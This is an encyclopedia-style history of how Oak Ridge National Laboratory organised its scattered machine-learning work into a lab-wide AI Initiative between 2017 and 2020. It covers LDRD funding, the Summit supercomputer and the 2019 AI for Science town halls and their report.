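# The founding and early history of Oak Ridge National Laboratory's AI Initiative

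## Oak Ridge and its AI work before the initiative

The AI Initiative at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) is a laboratory-wide artificial intelligence research programme. An AI Program Director leads it, and ORNL pays for it from a fund for research that the laboratory chooses itself. ORNL developed the initiative between 2017 and 2020 to give a common direction to machine-learning work that its scientists had until then pursued project by project, in fields as different as neutrino physics and cancer records.

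ORNL grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build an atomic bomb, which took over a farming valley in East Tennessee. ORNL's *80 Years of Great Science* counts the laboratory's age from 1943. The US Department of Energy (DOE) now owns it, along with 16 other national laboratories, and a contractor, UT-Battelle, runs it. The laboratory's wartime origin partly explains the range of its work. Nuclear research needed reactors, heavy calculation and secrecy, and ORNL still has facilities and programmes that reflect those needs: a research reactor, the Spallation Neutron Source (which sends beams of neutrons through materials to reveal their structure), a line of supercomputers, and programmes in cybersecurity and nuclear security. In early 2017 it had a yearly budget of about $1.5 billion, some 4,750 employees and about 3,200 research guests a year, according to the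 *Subcommittee on LDRD Review Final Report to the Committee* (2017). The report came from a panel of the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (ASCAC), which advises DOE. The panel visited ORNL that winter to see how the laboratory spends its discretionary money.

### Research that the laboratory chooses

A sponsor, usually an office of DOE and sometimes another federal agency, chooses and pays for most research at ORNL. Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) is the exception. According to DOE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Congress authorised the laboratories in 1977 to spend part of their operating budgets on research that employees suggested. The scheme has been called LDRD since 1991.

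The laboratory funds LDRD by charging every programme, including its work for other agencies, a percentage of its spending, rather than through a separate federal grant. Congress caps the total at 6 per cent of a laboratory's operating and equipment budget. For fiscal year 2018, DOE (2019) counted 1,986 LDRD projects across its laboratories, at a cost of $590.83 million. ORNL charged a moderate 3.1 per cent in fiscal 2016, which raised $44 million, then increased the rate to 4 per cent for 2017. The fund was therefore growing just before ORNL began to spend it on AI as a subject in its own right.

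Of the $44 million, $35 million went into the Director's R&D Fund, which supported 105 projects at an average of about $330,000. A Seed Money Fund spent $5.6 million on 60 smaller projects, meant for ideas outside the laboratory's declared priorities, and fellowships for promising young researchers took the rest. Initiatives belong to the Director's R&D Fund. ASCAC's panel described how ORNL chose projects there:

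1. The laboratory's leaders hold a yearly retreat and write an agenda, with a ten-year vision, goals for the next three years and a plan for each initiative.
2. They issue a call for proposals built around those priorities, and staff scientists respond.
3. Specialists judge the science of each proposal, and a review committee for the initiative recommends the ones it wants.
4. The leadership team weighs the recommendations against each other, and the Deputy Director for Science and Technology makes the selection.
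5. DOE checks that the chosen projects serve its missions and do not duplicate other work, and gives or withholds its agreement.

Projects that run for several years undergo a new review before each additional year of funding and normally receive no more than three years in total. DOE's current order, *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026), no longer requires the department's local office to agree to every project. It still limits LDRD to forefront research relevant to DOE's missions and bars laboratories from using the fund to expand tasks that DOE or another customer already pays for.

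A project is a team with a question, a budget and an end date. An initiative is a subject in which the laboratory has decided to fund many such projects over several years, and it can outlast all of them. A senior manager guides it and a committee chooses among the proposals. An initiative also differs from ORNL's research divisions, user facilities and DOE-funded programmes. The research divisions are the permanent departments that employ the scientists, including those who win initiative money. A user facility is a large instrument or computer that DOE runs for scientists from anywhere. At the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which houses the supercomputers, about 60 per cent of computing time goes to winners of an open national competition, and DOE and the facility's own managers allot the rest in roughly equal shares. In a DOE-funded programme, DOE sets the goals and the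 laboratory cannot redirect the money. One example is the Exascale Computing Project, a national effort to prepare for computers that perform a quintillion calculations a second.

The AI Initiative is an LDRD initiative. Prasanna Balaprakash calls it the "AI LDRD initiative" in *ORNL's AI Initiative*, slides from his time as its director. It apparently did not yet exist in early 2017, when ASCAC's panel named nine areas in which ORNL had initiative committees. These included quantum computing, cybersecurity, neutron science and mathematics for exascale computers, but not AI. The panel offered the nine as examples, so the absence of AI does not prove that there was no AI initiative. But a list that included quantum materials would probably have included machine learning if the laboratory had considered it a priority.

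### From written rules to graphics chips

ORNL had explored AI once before. Carroll Johnson, a crystallographer at the laboratory, spent a sabbatical at Stanford University, where he helped with a program that worked out the atomic structure of proteins. He returned in 1976, and in October 1979 he assembled a panel of scientists and computer engineers to launch the Oak Ridge Applied Artificial Intelligence Project, which was meant to find out whether AI was useful to a research laboratory. The panel chose to explore its use in spectroscopy (identifying substances from the radiation they absorb or the masses of their fragments), environmental management, nuclear fuel reprocessing, and help for programmers.

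AI at the time meant expert systems, programs that apply "if-then" rules written by people. Johnson's group used EXPERT, a system from Rutgers University. He interviewed chemists about how they read a spectrum and, according to ORNL's *Time Warp*, ended up with nearly 1,500 pages of notes. The computer could use such rules to recognise functional groups, the parts of a molecule that take part in reactions, in organic molecules with up to 15 carbon atoms. One of the chemists was Michelle Buchanan, then early in her career. By 2018 she was the laboratory's deputy for science and technology, the official who selects LDRD projects.

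*Spills problem and applied Artificial Intelligence* describes a later program that ORNL staff and a Knoxville firm wrote for finding, assessing and cleaning up hazardous spills. In 1984 the mathematician Alan Solomon reported on a module that monitored simulations of the heating and cooling of houses and was meant to print only new or unexpected results. Through the 1980s and early 1990s the laboratory's engineers built robots that could avoid obstacles, partly for work in places too dangerous for people, such as nuclear plants. ORNL also produced GRAIL, a gene-finding program used by the scientists who published the human genome in 2001.

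People had to write every rule in an expert system, and the rules were often imprecise. More interviewing could not fix this, and interest declined. ORNL's *Tracing throughlines*, a history on the laboratory's website, presents the years since 1979 as one continuous story. That is fair for the applications, since the task was and still is to read the output of scientific instruments, but the methods have little in common. A neural network consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than written rules. A training program alters the weights bit by bit until the network's answers match a set of examples. This technique is called "deep learning" when the network has many layers.

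In 2012 ORNL opened Titan, a supercomputer with more than 18,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), mainly to run physical simulations. Engineers had designed GPUs to draw images, which requires doing the same small calculation on thousands of points at once. That ability also suits simulations and the enormous amount of simple arithmetic needed to train neural networks. In 2014 the data scientist Robert Patton and his team wrote MENNDL, a program that bred and tested neural network designs on Titan so that scientists did not have to invent them by hand. According to *Learning to Scale the Summit*, by Joubert, Messer and colleagues, machine-learning jobs were running across many of Titan's nodes, the separate computers inside it, no later than 2015.

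### The shared machines and Summit

In July 2016 a data group at the OLCF started a Deep Learning Users Group, a forum where staff from any part of the laboratory could learn the technique and share their experience with it. More than 40 people came. "Scientists are figuring out what deep learning is," John Harney, a data specialist there, told OLCF (2016). By May 2018 the group had more than 100 members.

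The same group looked after the first shared machine, a DGX-1 that the OLCF received in late 2016. The chip company NVIDIA had built this computer for deep learning, with eight GPUs in a case the size of a large suitcase. It was installed beside the Compute and Data Environment for Science (CADES), which provides computing and data storage to ORNL's own researchers. When ORNL's *Advanced Data and Workflow Group sets up big data projects* appeared in June 2017, only a few early users had access, and they were still working out which jobs suited the machine and how to format their data. A year later, according to ORNL's fact sheet *Accelerating Scientific Discovery and National Security with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), CADES had two NVIDIA machines and research groups around the laboratory had five more.

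All this was small compared with Summit, Titan's successor, which ORNL was preparing in 2017 and unveiled on 8 June 2018. Summit had 4,608 nodes with six GPUs each, more than 27,000 in all. Its designers intended it for both simulation and AI, and several of their choices favoured neural networks.

Training a neural network often requires less numerical precision than simulating a reactor or a star. A simulation usually needs 64-bit numbers because rounding errors build up from one step to the next. For a network, 16 bits are often enough, because its weights are rough estimates that training keeps correcting. The shorter numbers take a quarter of the memory. Training also consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, and Summit's GPUs contain special circuits, called Tensor Cores, that multiply grids of 16-bit numbers very fast. Atchley (2018), in *Summit Architecture Overview*,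 therefore gave new users two peak speeds: 200 petaflops (200 quadrillion calculations a second) at 64 bits and 3.3 exaops (3.3 quintillion) at 16 bits, about 16 times as many.

Each node has 96 gigabytes of fast memory on its GPUs and another 1.6 terabytes of storage, so much of the training data can be kept close to the processors that use it. Fast links connect the processors within a node, and a high-speed network connects the nodes. These connections matter because thousands of GPUs may train copies of one neural network on different parts of the data, and they have to combine their updates at every step.

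Real programs ran well below Summit's theoretical peak speed. Joubert and colleagues list two examples from 2018. A network that identified extreme weather in climate images reached 1.13 exaflops on 4,560 nodes, about a third of the theoretical peak. Patton's team, using MENNDL with microscope images, measured 152.5 petaflops on 4,200 nodes, about a twentieth of the peak. Software was part of the problem. insideHPC's *Scaling Deep Learning for Scientific Workloads on the #1 Summit Supercomputer* (2019) reports that deep-learning packages did not always work well with a supercomputer's job queues and file systems. In 2019, about a fifth of the Summit projects in the open national competition used AI.

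### What "scattered" meant

Around 2017, a scientist at ORNL who wanted to try deep learning could find a class, a computer and some colleagues, but the laboratory's AI work had no common plan or budget. The groups belonged to separate directorates, the laboratory's top-level departments, and the projects had developed according to the needs of the people who used them.

Oak Ridge's AI projects in those years included four on different scientific problems. One team worked with the National Cancer Institute to train networks to extract facts from the text of anonymised cancer reports. Another team in the same collaboration worked on simulations of moving molecules as part of CANDLE, a cancer project supported by the Exascale Computing Project. Physicists on MINERvA, an experiment at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory near Chicago, needed to sort neutrino events quickly, without hours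 of retraining for each new batch. Sergei Kalinin's microscopists wanted to follow single atoms through thousands of images. A language tool for medical reports was of little direct use to the microscopists, and neither they nor the cancer-report team had a sponsor who would have paid them to find out what the two problems had in common.

Kalinin saw another gap between the people who had the data and those who had the methods. He told ORNL in 2018 that machine learning finds correlations while scientists think in terms of causes, and that "we need to learn to speak each other's language".

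The separation was only partial. Arvind Ramanathan, a computer scientist, worked on the cancer-text project, was a technical lead of CANDLE, and was among the first users of the larger NVIDIA machines that ORNL bought in 2018. In ORNL (2019), he also discussed an LDRD project on steering molecular simulations with AI. Arjun Shankar ran both CADES and the OLCF data group behind the users' forum. People like these could carry ideas between projects. ORNL's accounts of the period don't show that scattering the work led to waste or duplication, and it may have been a reasonable way to explore a new technique.

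An internal initiative could not simply merge the projects, because a sponsor's money has to be spent on that sponsor's work. It could pay for new research that linked the projects or ran alongside them. This opportunity existed when David Womble, formerly of Sandia National Laboratories, began as AI Program Director on 30 October 2017 (Huotari, 2017, *ORNL names director of artificial intelligence*).

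## When the separate projects became one initiative

ORNL hired an AI director before it announced an AI programme. David Womble had been in the job for three weeks when ORNL announced his appointment in a press release of 21 November, *David Womble named ORNL AI Program Director* (2017). His job was to guide the laboratory's strategy for AI and machine learning in high-performance computing, plan long-term programmes and lead projects. He also had to make the work useful to DOE's Office of Science, for which UT-Battelle manages the laboratory. The release does not mention an "AI Initiative" or a budget.

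In 30 years at Sandia, Womble had worked on numerical mathematics and on algorithms that stay efficient as computers get larger. He had won the Gordon Bell Prize, a yearly award for high-performance computing, and had been deputy for the programme that develops simulation hardware and software for Sandia's nuclear weapons work. This supercomputing experience was useful to a laboratory about to open Summit.

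In *Balaprakash named director of ORNL’s Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, its 2023 announcement of Womble's successor, ORNL called Womble the initiative's first director and dated his appointment to 2017. This is good evidence that the two posts were continuous, but weaker evidence that the initiative already existed in 2017, because a laboratory may well hire someone to design a programme that does not yet exist.

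### A name and some money

In its May 2018 fact sheet, ORNL reported "a significant internal research investment toward an AI Initiative" and said the initiative "will harness" the laboratory's expertise, computers and user facilities. When ORNL revised the sheet in January 2020, as *Artificial Intelligence for Science and National Security*, it kept much of the text but changed "will harness" to "harnesses". So by May 2018 the laboratory had committed money and chosen a name, but it still had to build most of what it described.

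The LDRD fund's calendar supports the same conclusion. The federal fiscal year begins on 1 October, so Womble arrived four weeks into fiscal 2018, probably too late to influence that year's main call for proposals. The first full round he could have shaped was for fiscal 2019, which began in October 2018. The wording of the fact sheet suggests that ORNL found some money for AI earlier, during fiscal 2018.

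*ORNL Overview* (Keim and Riedinger, 2018), a slide deck presented on 17 July 2018, lists ten major science and technology initiatives, and AI is not one of them. Keim was the laboratory's director of communications and presumably knew what its leaders wanted to publicise. The ten are very broad, though (one is to advance the laboratory's "science and innovation culture"), and an AI programme could have come under the heading about taking computing and data analytics "to exascale and beyond". The slides are therefore compatible with an AI Initiative existing in July 2018, but not with its already being a headline priority like neutron science or nuclear technology.

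By the autumn Womble was presenting the initiative to outsiders. On 2 November he gave a half-hour talk, *An Overview of AI Initiative and Research at ORNL*, at a one-day meeting on the future of computing (Womble, 2018). ORNL's history of its AI work also gives 2018 as the year the laboratory launched a "lab-wide AI initiative to centralize its endeavors in the field".

### The undated announcement

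ORNL also issued a press release announcing that it had established a "labwide AI Initiative". The release would be the obvious founding document, but it is undated. Jenkins's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative established at Oak Ridge National Laboratory*, which carried the text in a trade magazine, is also undated, so the date has to be inferred from the contents.

The release describes Summit as having "debuted in June 2018" and as still the world's most powerful supercomputer, a position it lost to Japan's Fugaku in June 2020, so the release dates from between those months. It also mentions NVIDIA's larger DGX-2 machines, but ORNL bought its first ones in 2018, so that barely narrows the range.

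The mention of Frontier, Summit's successor, is a more promising clue to the release's date. Jeff Nichols, who ran the computing directorate, said in the release that ORNL had "begun preparing for the post-Summit world via Frontier". This suggests a date in 2019, because DOE announced the contract for Frontier with the manufacturer Cray that May. But Nichols could have mentioned Frontier earlier, since Oak Ridge Today, a local news site, had already reported that ORNL would get the machine. The release also omits Cray's name and Frontier's expected speed, which a publicist writing after May 2019 would probably have included.

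The release also promoted ORNL's Artificial Intelligence Summer Institute, which pairs students with the laboratory's researchers. A call for applicants on Zintellect, a site for research internships, closed on 31 March 2019. That deadline fits a release from the preceding winter or spring, though ORNL could have advertised the institute at other times. The release most likely dates from late 2018 or the first half of 2019, but its text doesn't narrow the date further.

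The best founding date for the initiative is 2018. ORNL had used the name and committed money by May of that year. The release publicising the programme as a labwide one came some time after that summer, possibly in 2019, but it cannot mark the beginning because it announced something that the laboratory "has established". A founding date of 2017 would reflect only the director's appointment that October.

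### Where the money came from

"Internal research investment" almost certainly meant LDRD, since that is the main source of research money a national laboratory can direct for itself. Neither the fact sheets nor the release names the fund. The direct evidence comes from the acknowledgements in scientific papers, where researchers have to state who funded their work.

*Deep learning of interface structures from the 4D STEM data* (February 2020) is the earliest clear case. The researchers used a neural network on electron-microscope data to study the boundary between two materials, where the atoms may have mixed or the surface may simply be rough. DOE's materials science programme supported the physical simulations, while the neural network research was "part of the AI Initiative", which the LDRD programme sponsored. The internal initiative made it possible for the laboratory to pay for an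 AI method to accompany sponsored materials science. The microscopist Sergei Kalinin worked on the DOE-funded side.

*Automated detection of corrosion in used nuclear fuel dry storage canisters* (March 2020) acknowledged funding from the AI Initiative. It also thanked a colleague for helping to supervise the nuclear project's interns at the 2019 summer institute, so the work was probably under way by that summer. One contributor to *Learning from learning machines* (2021) again acknowledged the AI Initiative as an LDRD programme.

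The evidence is thinner for the initiative's first year. *Exascale Deep Learning for Scientific Inverse Problems* (September 2019), on inferring what produced a measurement, received money from an ORNL LDRD project, but its acknowledgements do not mention the initiative. The project may have belonged to the initiative, or it may have won LDRD money by another route, as AI projects could before 2018. Publication lags behind funding by a year or more, so the papers from early 2020 appeared about when one would expect from projects that started in late 2018. They show that the initiative was an LDRD programme by the time the research was done. The wording strongly suggests that the May 2018 money came from the same fund.

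ORNL called the investment "significant" in both fact sheets but gave no figure. DOE's annual account of LDRD breaks spending down only by laboratory, not by initiative. ORNL's higher LDRD charge for fiscal 2017 would have raised about $57 million, which sets a ceiling because AI shared the fund with other research. At the average cost of a project in 2016, ten AI projects would have taken $3.3 million a year, but this is only an illustration because neither the fact sheets nor the release gives the number of projects.

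The first projects are equally hard to identify. ORNL reports to DOE each year on its LDRD work, but ORNL's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development Program* for fiscal 2019 summarizes completed projects, so one that began in October 2018 and ran for two or three years would belong in a later volume. The microscope and canister studies are early examples of projects the initiative funded, but there is no reason to think they were the first.

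### How much of the laboratory took part

A programme can be called "labwide" if scientists from any department may join it or, in a stricter sense, if it gives the whole laboratory's AI work a common plan. ORNL's events of 2019 are decent evidence of broad participation but much weaker evidence of a common plan.

On Monday, 29 July 2019, ORNL held its first AI Expo, a day of talks and posters for its own staff. According to ORNL's *AI Expo Showcases Lab's Diversity of Machine Learning and Deep Learning Research*, 12 people spoke and five directorates contributed 50 posters. More than half of the posters dealt with applications such as manufacturing, materials, national security, biology and nuclear science. The others addressed general problems, including the mathematical foundations of AI, the uncertainty of its results and how to run it at larger scale. A microscopist and a cancer researcher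 might share these general problems, which made them the natural subject matter for an initiative.

However, only the Computing and Computational Sciences Directorate sponsored the day. It aimed to share information within the laboratory's "AI community of practice", show off its capabilities and find needs that AI could meet. Researchers could present posters without changing what they were working on, and many of the 50 projects must have had sponsors of their own. ORNL held this first such event almost two years after Womble arrived, which also suggests that its AI researchers still needed introducing to each other. Thomas Zacharia, the laboratory's director, opened the Expo by comparing AI with high-performance computing 20 years earlier, and urged the staff to "think big" about an opportunity that ORNL had yet to take.

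The workshop of 19 and 20 September was meant to bring the laboratory's AI researchers together with those of its core partner universities and start new collaborations (*ORNL AI Workshop 2019*, 2019). The programme lists 20 people who gave talks or led discussions, 16 of them from universities (ORNL, 2019). Robert Patton spoke on mobility, and Catherine Schuman on neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware modelled on networks of nerve cells. Womble gave the last talk, "An Overview of the AI Initiative and the AI Strategy at ORNL". The laboratory evidently had a strategy by then that it was ready to explain to visitors, but the talk's title does not show how far that strategy governed anyone's research.

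The two papers are better evidence because they show what the initiative funded. One project concerned nuclear fuel storage and the other the structure of materials, so by early 2020 the initiative was supporting work well outside pure computer science, though two papers are a small sample.

ORNL's counts of people cannot settle the question, because each measures something different:

| Date | Count | What it measures |
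|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | More than 100 | Staff in the Deep Learning User Group |
| July 2019 | More than 500 | Scientists who had used some form of machine learning in their research |
| January 2020 | More than 300 | Staff "actively using" AI or machine learning |

The figure of 500 that Womble gave at the Expo includes anyone who had ever used machine learning in their work, perhaps for a single paper, while the figure of 300 from January 2020, six months later, covers current users. The difference between them is therefore not evidence of a decline. The earlier rise from 100 to 500 does not measure growth either, because people could use machine learning without joining a forum about it. Keim and Riedinger reported 4,400 employees in 2018, of which 500 is about 11 per cent and 300 about 7 per cent. None of the three figures is a count of people whom the initiative paid.

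The patent count is even less informative. ORNL claimed ten AI-related patents in the release on Womble's appointment and repeated that number in both fact sheets and in the announcement of the initiative. Patents take years to obtain, so two years without a new one would not be unusual, but ORNL may also not have updated the figure. The laboratory as a whole received 74 patents in fiscal 2017. A later version of ORNL's *AI Initiative* page lists "more than ten".

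### Hiring and training

ORNL presented Womble's appointment as one of several moves to strengthen its AI work. The May 2018 and January 2020 fact sheets both use the phrase "a series of strategic hires". In the announcement that Jenkins reprinted, the laboratory said it planned to recruit more AI experts. None of these documents gives the number of people hired or the directorates they joined.

Training is better documented, though much of it was older than the initiative. The user group dated from 2016. By November 2017 ORNL and NVIDIA had held a series of deep-learning workshops, and the laboratory had set up a doctoral programme in data science and engineering with the University of Tennessee's Bredesen Center. ORNL later listed the user group and the doctoral programme in its announcement of the initiative. It was reasonable to treat them as parts of one effort, but Womble cannot have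 started them.

The summer institute can more plausibly be counted as part of the initiative, at least in its results, because the canister study connects the institute's 2019 interns with a project on the initiative's budget. At the Expo, Zacharia spoke of a larger plan for a new institute that would seek to enrol 500 graduate students from the University of Tennessee to do research in AI and other subjects alongside the laboratory's staff.

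### The same move at Argonne

Argonne National Laboratory, a DOE laboratory near Chicago, was doing much the same thing at the same time. Its late-2019 article *Artificial Intelligence* described a "Laboratory-wide AI for Science initiative" that had made significant progress over the previous two years. That puts the start around the end of 2017, within months of Womble's appointment. Both laboratories had therefore begun before February 2019, when the White House issued an executive order on American leadership in AI.

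The two also had similar reasons. Rick Stevens, who led Argonne's computing directorate, said AI had until recently been a loose collection of methods whose users did not necessarily tell each other about their progress. Argonne also used LDRD money for some of its AI research, including software that controls the making of materials in a flame. It counted more than 60 AI-related investigations, but this figure, like ORNL's staff counts, covers AI work at the laboratory whether or not it was connected to the initiative.

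ORNL had two apparent advantages over Argonne. It had appointed a director specifically for AI, while Stevens, the most prominent person in Argonne's account, had a whole directorate to run. ORNL's scientists could also already train networks on Summit, while Argonne was waiting for Aurora, a supercomputer then due in 2021. But two laboratories with large computers, many kinds of scientific data and the same discretionary fund reached a similar solution within about a year, so ORNL's initiative was probably not a response to disorder found only there. In 2019 the two laboratories took their solution to the rest of DOE's laboratories through the AI for Science town halls.

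## The AI for Science town halls and their report

Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley national laboratories modelled the AI for Science town halls on the 2007 town halls at which scientists had discussed exascale computing. More than ten workshops followed those earlier meetings, then work by DOE's advisory committee on computing, and eventually the Exascale Computing Initiative, a large DOE programme that covered both new supercomputers and the software to run on them. The co-chairs of the AI town halls were Jeff Nichols of ORNL, Rick Stevens of Argonne and Katherine Yelick of Berkeley, all associate directors of their laboratories. They reminded the committee of the exascale history on 23 September 2019, when three of the four AI meetings were over, and were looking for "the next big thing, complementing exascale" (Nichols, Stevens and Yelick, 2019, *AI for Science Town Halls*).

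Womble (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Science Townhall Summary*, stated the aim more bluntly, listing among the objectives laying the groundwork for a programme at the scale of the Exascale Computing Project. That project, the software and applications part of the exascale initiative, cost about $1.8 billion over seven years. So the meetings were meant to collect scientific ideas and to prepare a request for money.

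According to the Department of Energy's *Opportunities and Challenges from Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2020), the executive order of February 2019 had already told federal agencies to prioritise AI research, improve access to data and computing, keep the United States in the lead on technical standards, and train workers. But only Congress can appropriate money, so the laboratories still had to make a case for a new programme. By September DOE also had an Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office to speed up and coordinate AI work across the department. Four of its staff registered for the town halls, but the Washington meeting was sponsored by DOE's Office of Advanced Scientific Computing Research, which is responsible for the supercomputers at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley.

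### Four meetings in four months

Each of the first three meetings lasted two days and was held at a host laboratory. After a few general talks, participants split into small groups to discuss scientific fields on the first day and shared methods on the second. The main speakers were Stevens at Argonne, Yelick at Berkeley and Womble at ORNL, where Nichols ran the meeting. After Womble's talk, three ORNL researchers described large-scale AI in their own work: Sergei Kalinin on microscopy, Tom Kurfess on manufacturing and Georgia Tourassi on health.

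ORNL's staff also led much of the discussion. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI for Science Town Hall* (2019) lists 53 co-leads across 17 groups. Of these, 34 came from ORNL, with at least one in every group, and the other 19 came from other DOE laboratories. Some of the subjects reflected local interests. Manufacturing, transport and energy generation each had a group at Oak Ridge, while Argonne had two broader groups, one on engineering and technology and one on energy.

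At the Washington meeting, the co-chairs summarised the first three meetings and the groups reviewed draft text. The agenda in the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence for Science Town Hall Meeting* (2019) also listed outsiders, including an energy analyst from Bloomberg, three companies designing AI chips, and officials from the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the National Security Agency. ORNL staff co-led 13 of the 15 groups. Womble co-led the group on the foundations of machine learning. Prasanna Balaprakash, then at Argonne, co-led the group on AI for computer science and would succeed Womble at ORNL in 2023.

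### How many people came

The organisers gave two sets of figures:

| Meeting | Dates in 2019 | Nichols and colleagues, September 2019 | Womble, March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argonne | 22–23 July | 357 participants | 357 registrations |
| Oak Ridge | 20–21 August | 319 participants | 330 registrations |
| Berkeley | 11–12 September | 358 in person, 121 online | 349 registrations, about 100 online |
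| Washington | 22–23 October | Not yet held | 273 registrations |

At Oak Ridge, 11 people may have registered but not attended. Absences can't explain the Berkeley figures, because the count of attendees there is higher than the later count of registrations, so the organisers probably did not use the terms consistently. The differences are small, and turnout at all three laboratories exceeded the 200 to 300 people that Oak Ridge National Laboratory had predicted for each meeting.

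The totals differ more. Womble's registrations add up to 1,309, excluding the online audience, but someone who signed up for three meetings counts three times. The final report prints a combined list of about 1,130 names. This is a better guide to the number of different people, although a few appear twice (one Argonne mathematician is listed under both his first name and his surname) and some may not have attended. The report's attendance figure of "more than 1,000" is therefore reasonable. The Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee's *Final Draft of Report to the Committee* (2020) gives the attendance as "over 1300 scientists", which mistakes registrations for people. They were not all scientists either, since the list includes staff from computer vendors such as Dell and Cray, staff from a congressional office, and a reporter from *Science*.

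About 70 per cent of the people on the list worked for DOE laboratories. Womble also counted 39 companies and more than 90 universities, but most of these had only one or two people on the list.

### From set questions to chapters

The organisers gave the groups standard questions to make their answers comparable. Each group on a scientific field had to name a challenge and explain why it mattered, what kind of AI it needed, how much data and computing it involved, and whether the goal was three, five or ten years away. Each group on shared methods had to state the problem, why it mattered, which applications needed a solution, and why DOE was the right agency to work on it.

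The Oak Ridge group on the numerical aspects of learning shows how this worked. Clayton Webster of ORNL led it with Stefan Wild and Sandeep Madireddy of Argonne, and one of its four proposals was for "robust" machine learning. The group's slides, which Nichols and colleagues reproduced, used slightly different headings but covered most of the same ground:

- The problem was to build models that are both accurate and stable, meaning that small disturbances in the data do not upset the results. A network that identifies a defect in a microscope image should give the same answer when the image is slightly noisier. The group wanted to achieve this through the design of the network, the weights it starts with and the method of training.
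- It mattered because errors can have worse consequences in scientific and other high-risk uses than in many commercial ones.
- As for the applications, the group answered that every AI model used in science needed robustness. This is plausible but gives a funder no help in deciding where to begin.
- DOE was suited to the work because its data and their noise differ from those of industry, its computers could run the tests, and its many fields of research would provide varied test cases.

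Within three to five years, the group wanted to have shared databases and challenge problems for testing robustness, as well as measures of robustness that designers would routinely use when choosing a network. It expected a rigorous mathematical theory to take 10 to 15 years.

After the Berkeley meeting, writers condensed the results of all three town halls. Fourteen teams, seven on fields and seven on methods, were each to produce a six-page summary and 12 slides for participants in Washington to check and amend. The Washington meeting had 15 groups, and the final report has 16 chapters. Fusion is the only chapter that had no group of its own on the Washington agenda.

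The proposal on robustness went into the chapter on AI foundations but lost much of its detail. The chapter recommends research on how models cope with bad data, deliberate attacks and rare events, and on the range of inputs beyond which their errors grow. It also includes robustness in one of its four proposed investments. But it omits the shared test databases and target dates, which would have let people check later whether the work had succeeded. Some loss was probably unavoidable in merging the notes of dozens of groups.

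### The report of February 2020

insideHPC's *Argonne Publishes AI for Science Report* (2020) announced the result in February. Stevens, Nichols and Yelick (2020), in *AI for Science*, present nine chapters on uses of AI, from chemistry to computer science, and seven on the methods, software, data and machines these would require. All 16 have the same structure: the state of the art, the major challenges, the advances expected in the next decade, ways to speed them up, and the likely outcomes.

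The co-chairs mainly recommended linked programmes in new applications, software, mathematical foundations and hardware, without giving a detailed implementation plan. They wanted DOE to build AI tools that many fields could reuse, because most early projects had written their own software. One such tool is the surrogate model, a network trained to imitate a slow simulation and give an approximate answer much faster. Other tools would design materials or control experiments.

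They also suggested two roadmaps to pursue with industry. One would continue to develop DOE's largest computers to serve AI as well as simulation. The other, "Instrument-to-Edge", would create common tools for running experiments, with some of the computing done at the "edge", right beside the instrument. Some electron microscopes and X-ray sources need a response within about 100 nanoseconds, and no signal could travel to a distant supercomputer and back in that time.

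Some of the forecasts are weakly supported. The chemistry chapter suggests that machine learning could cut the time to discover a new class of battery materials from 14 years to less than five. It illustrates this with a timeline of past discoveries, which shows how slow the old approach was but isn't evidence for the predicted speedup.

The report is more cautious about whether AI can be trusted. The foundations chapter describes the practical use of machine learning as still "predominantly an art" and makes assurance one of its three grand challenges. Assurance means establishing that a model's design, training and use suit its purpose. This includes determining whether its results are valid and reproducible, how uncertain they are, whether it can withstand faulty or hostile data, and whether people can understand how it reached its answer.

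Validating a model, in the chapter's sense, means showing that it reaches the right answer for the right reason. A single set of training data usually can't show this, however well the model scores. For example, a network trained to spot damaged material in images from one microscope may have learned what damage looks like, or it may be relying on a quirk of that microscope that happened to accompany the damaged samples. More images of the same kind would not show which. The chapter proposes forming a hypothesis about what would happen if one factor changed, then designing an experiment that changes it.

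Uncertainty is also difficult to measure. A change too small to see can make a network misclassify an image. Bayesian neural networks, which treat weights as ranges of likely values instead of single numbers, offered one way to estimate how far to trust an answer, but they needed too much computing for many problems. The chapter identifies these gaps but doesn't set a standard for models to meet.

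The more ambitious chapters describe future laboratories that choose their own experiments and defences that respond to cyberattacks faster than a person could. Yet such systems need the assurance that the foundations chapter lists as an unsolved problem. The co-chairs considered verifiable trust as important as capabilities in critical services, but they did not require progress on assurance before work on the applications started. Womble gave assurance more prominence in his own summary of March 2020, where it was one of three themes. It was also a concern of ORNL's initiative.

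### What agreement among the laboratories can show

The writing team stood to benefit from the programme the report proposed, since 82 of its 85 members worked for DOE laboratories, 23 of them for ORNL. Argonne National Laboratory's *AI for Science* (2020), the catalogue entry for the report, lists the three host laboratories among its sponsors. The standard questions also favoured the case for DOE. "Why DOE?" invited reasons for DOE to do the work, and no standard question covered whether a university or a company could do it better, or what DOE should give up to pay for it.

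The report is therefore good evidence of what laboratory scientists wanted to do and which obstacles they expected, but poor evidence that a large AI programme would be a better use of public money than the alternatives. The co-chairs cited "overflowing attendance" as a sign that DOE's scientists were ready, but people also turn up in large numbers when they expect funding. The frank passages on assurance also call for some caution. Researchers who admit that they don't understand their tools are usually more believable than those who boast about them, but this admission was also an argument for more research money.

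There is still a good case for this approach. Few people outside the laboratories know how fast a neutron detector produces data or which simulations take too long, and DOE can't plan sensibly without that knowledge. The organisers left one big question open by asking the groups whether progress would come from a few huge projects or from thousands of small teams. They also published the agendas and the names of registrants and writers, so outsiders can see who took part. The exascale precedent is encouraging too, because the process that began with the 2007 meetings eventually produced working machines, including ORNL's Frontier in 2022. An independent review of the proposal was the obvious next step.

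### From a proposal to a national programme

DOE's Office of Science asked its computing advisory committee for such a review. *AI for Science* (Stevens, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) gave May 2020 as the expected date, but the final draft is dated September. The subcommittee recommended a ten-year AI for Science initiative with funding on the same scale as the exascale effort. The work would move from research to development to deployment, with the stages overlapping because practical use would raise new questions. The subcommittee argued that letting each field adopt AI in its own way would create an inefficient patchwork. ORNL had set up its laboratory-wide initiative for much the same reason.

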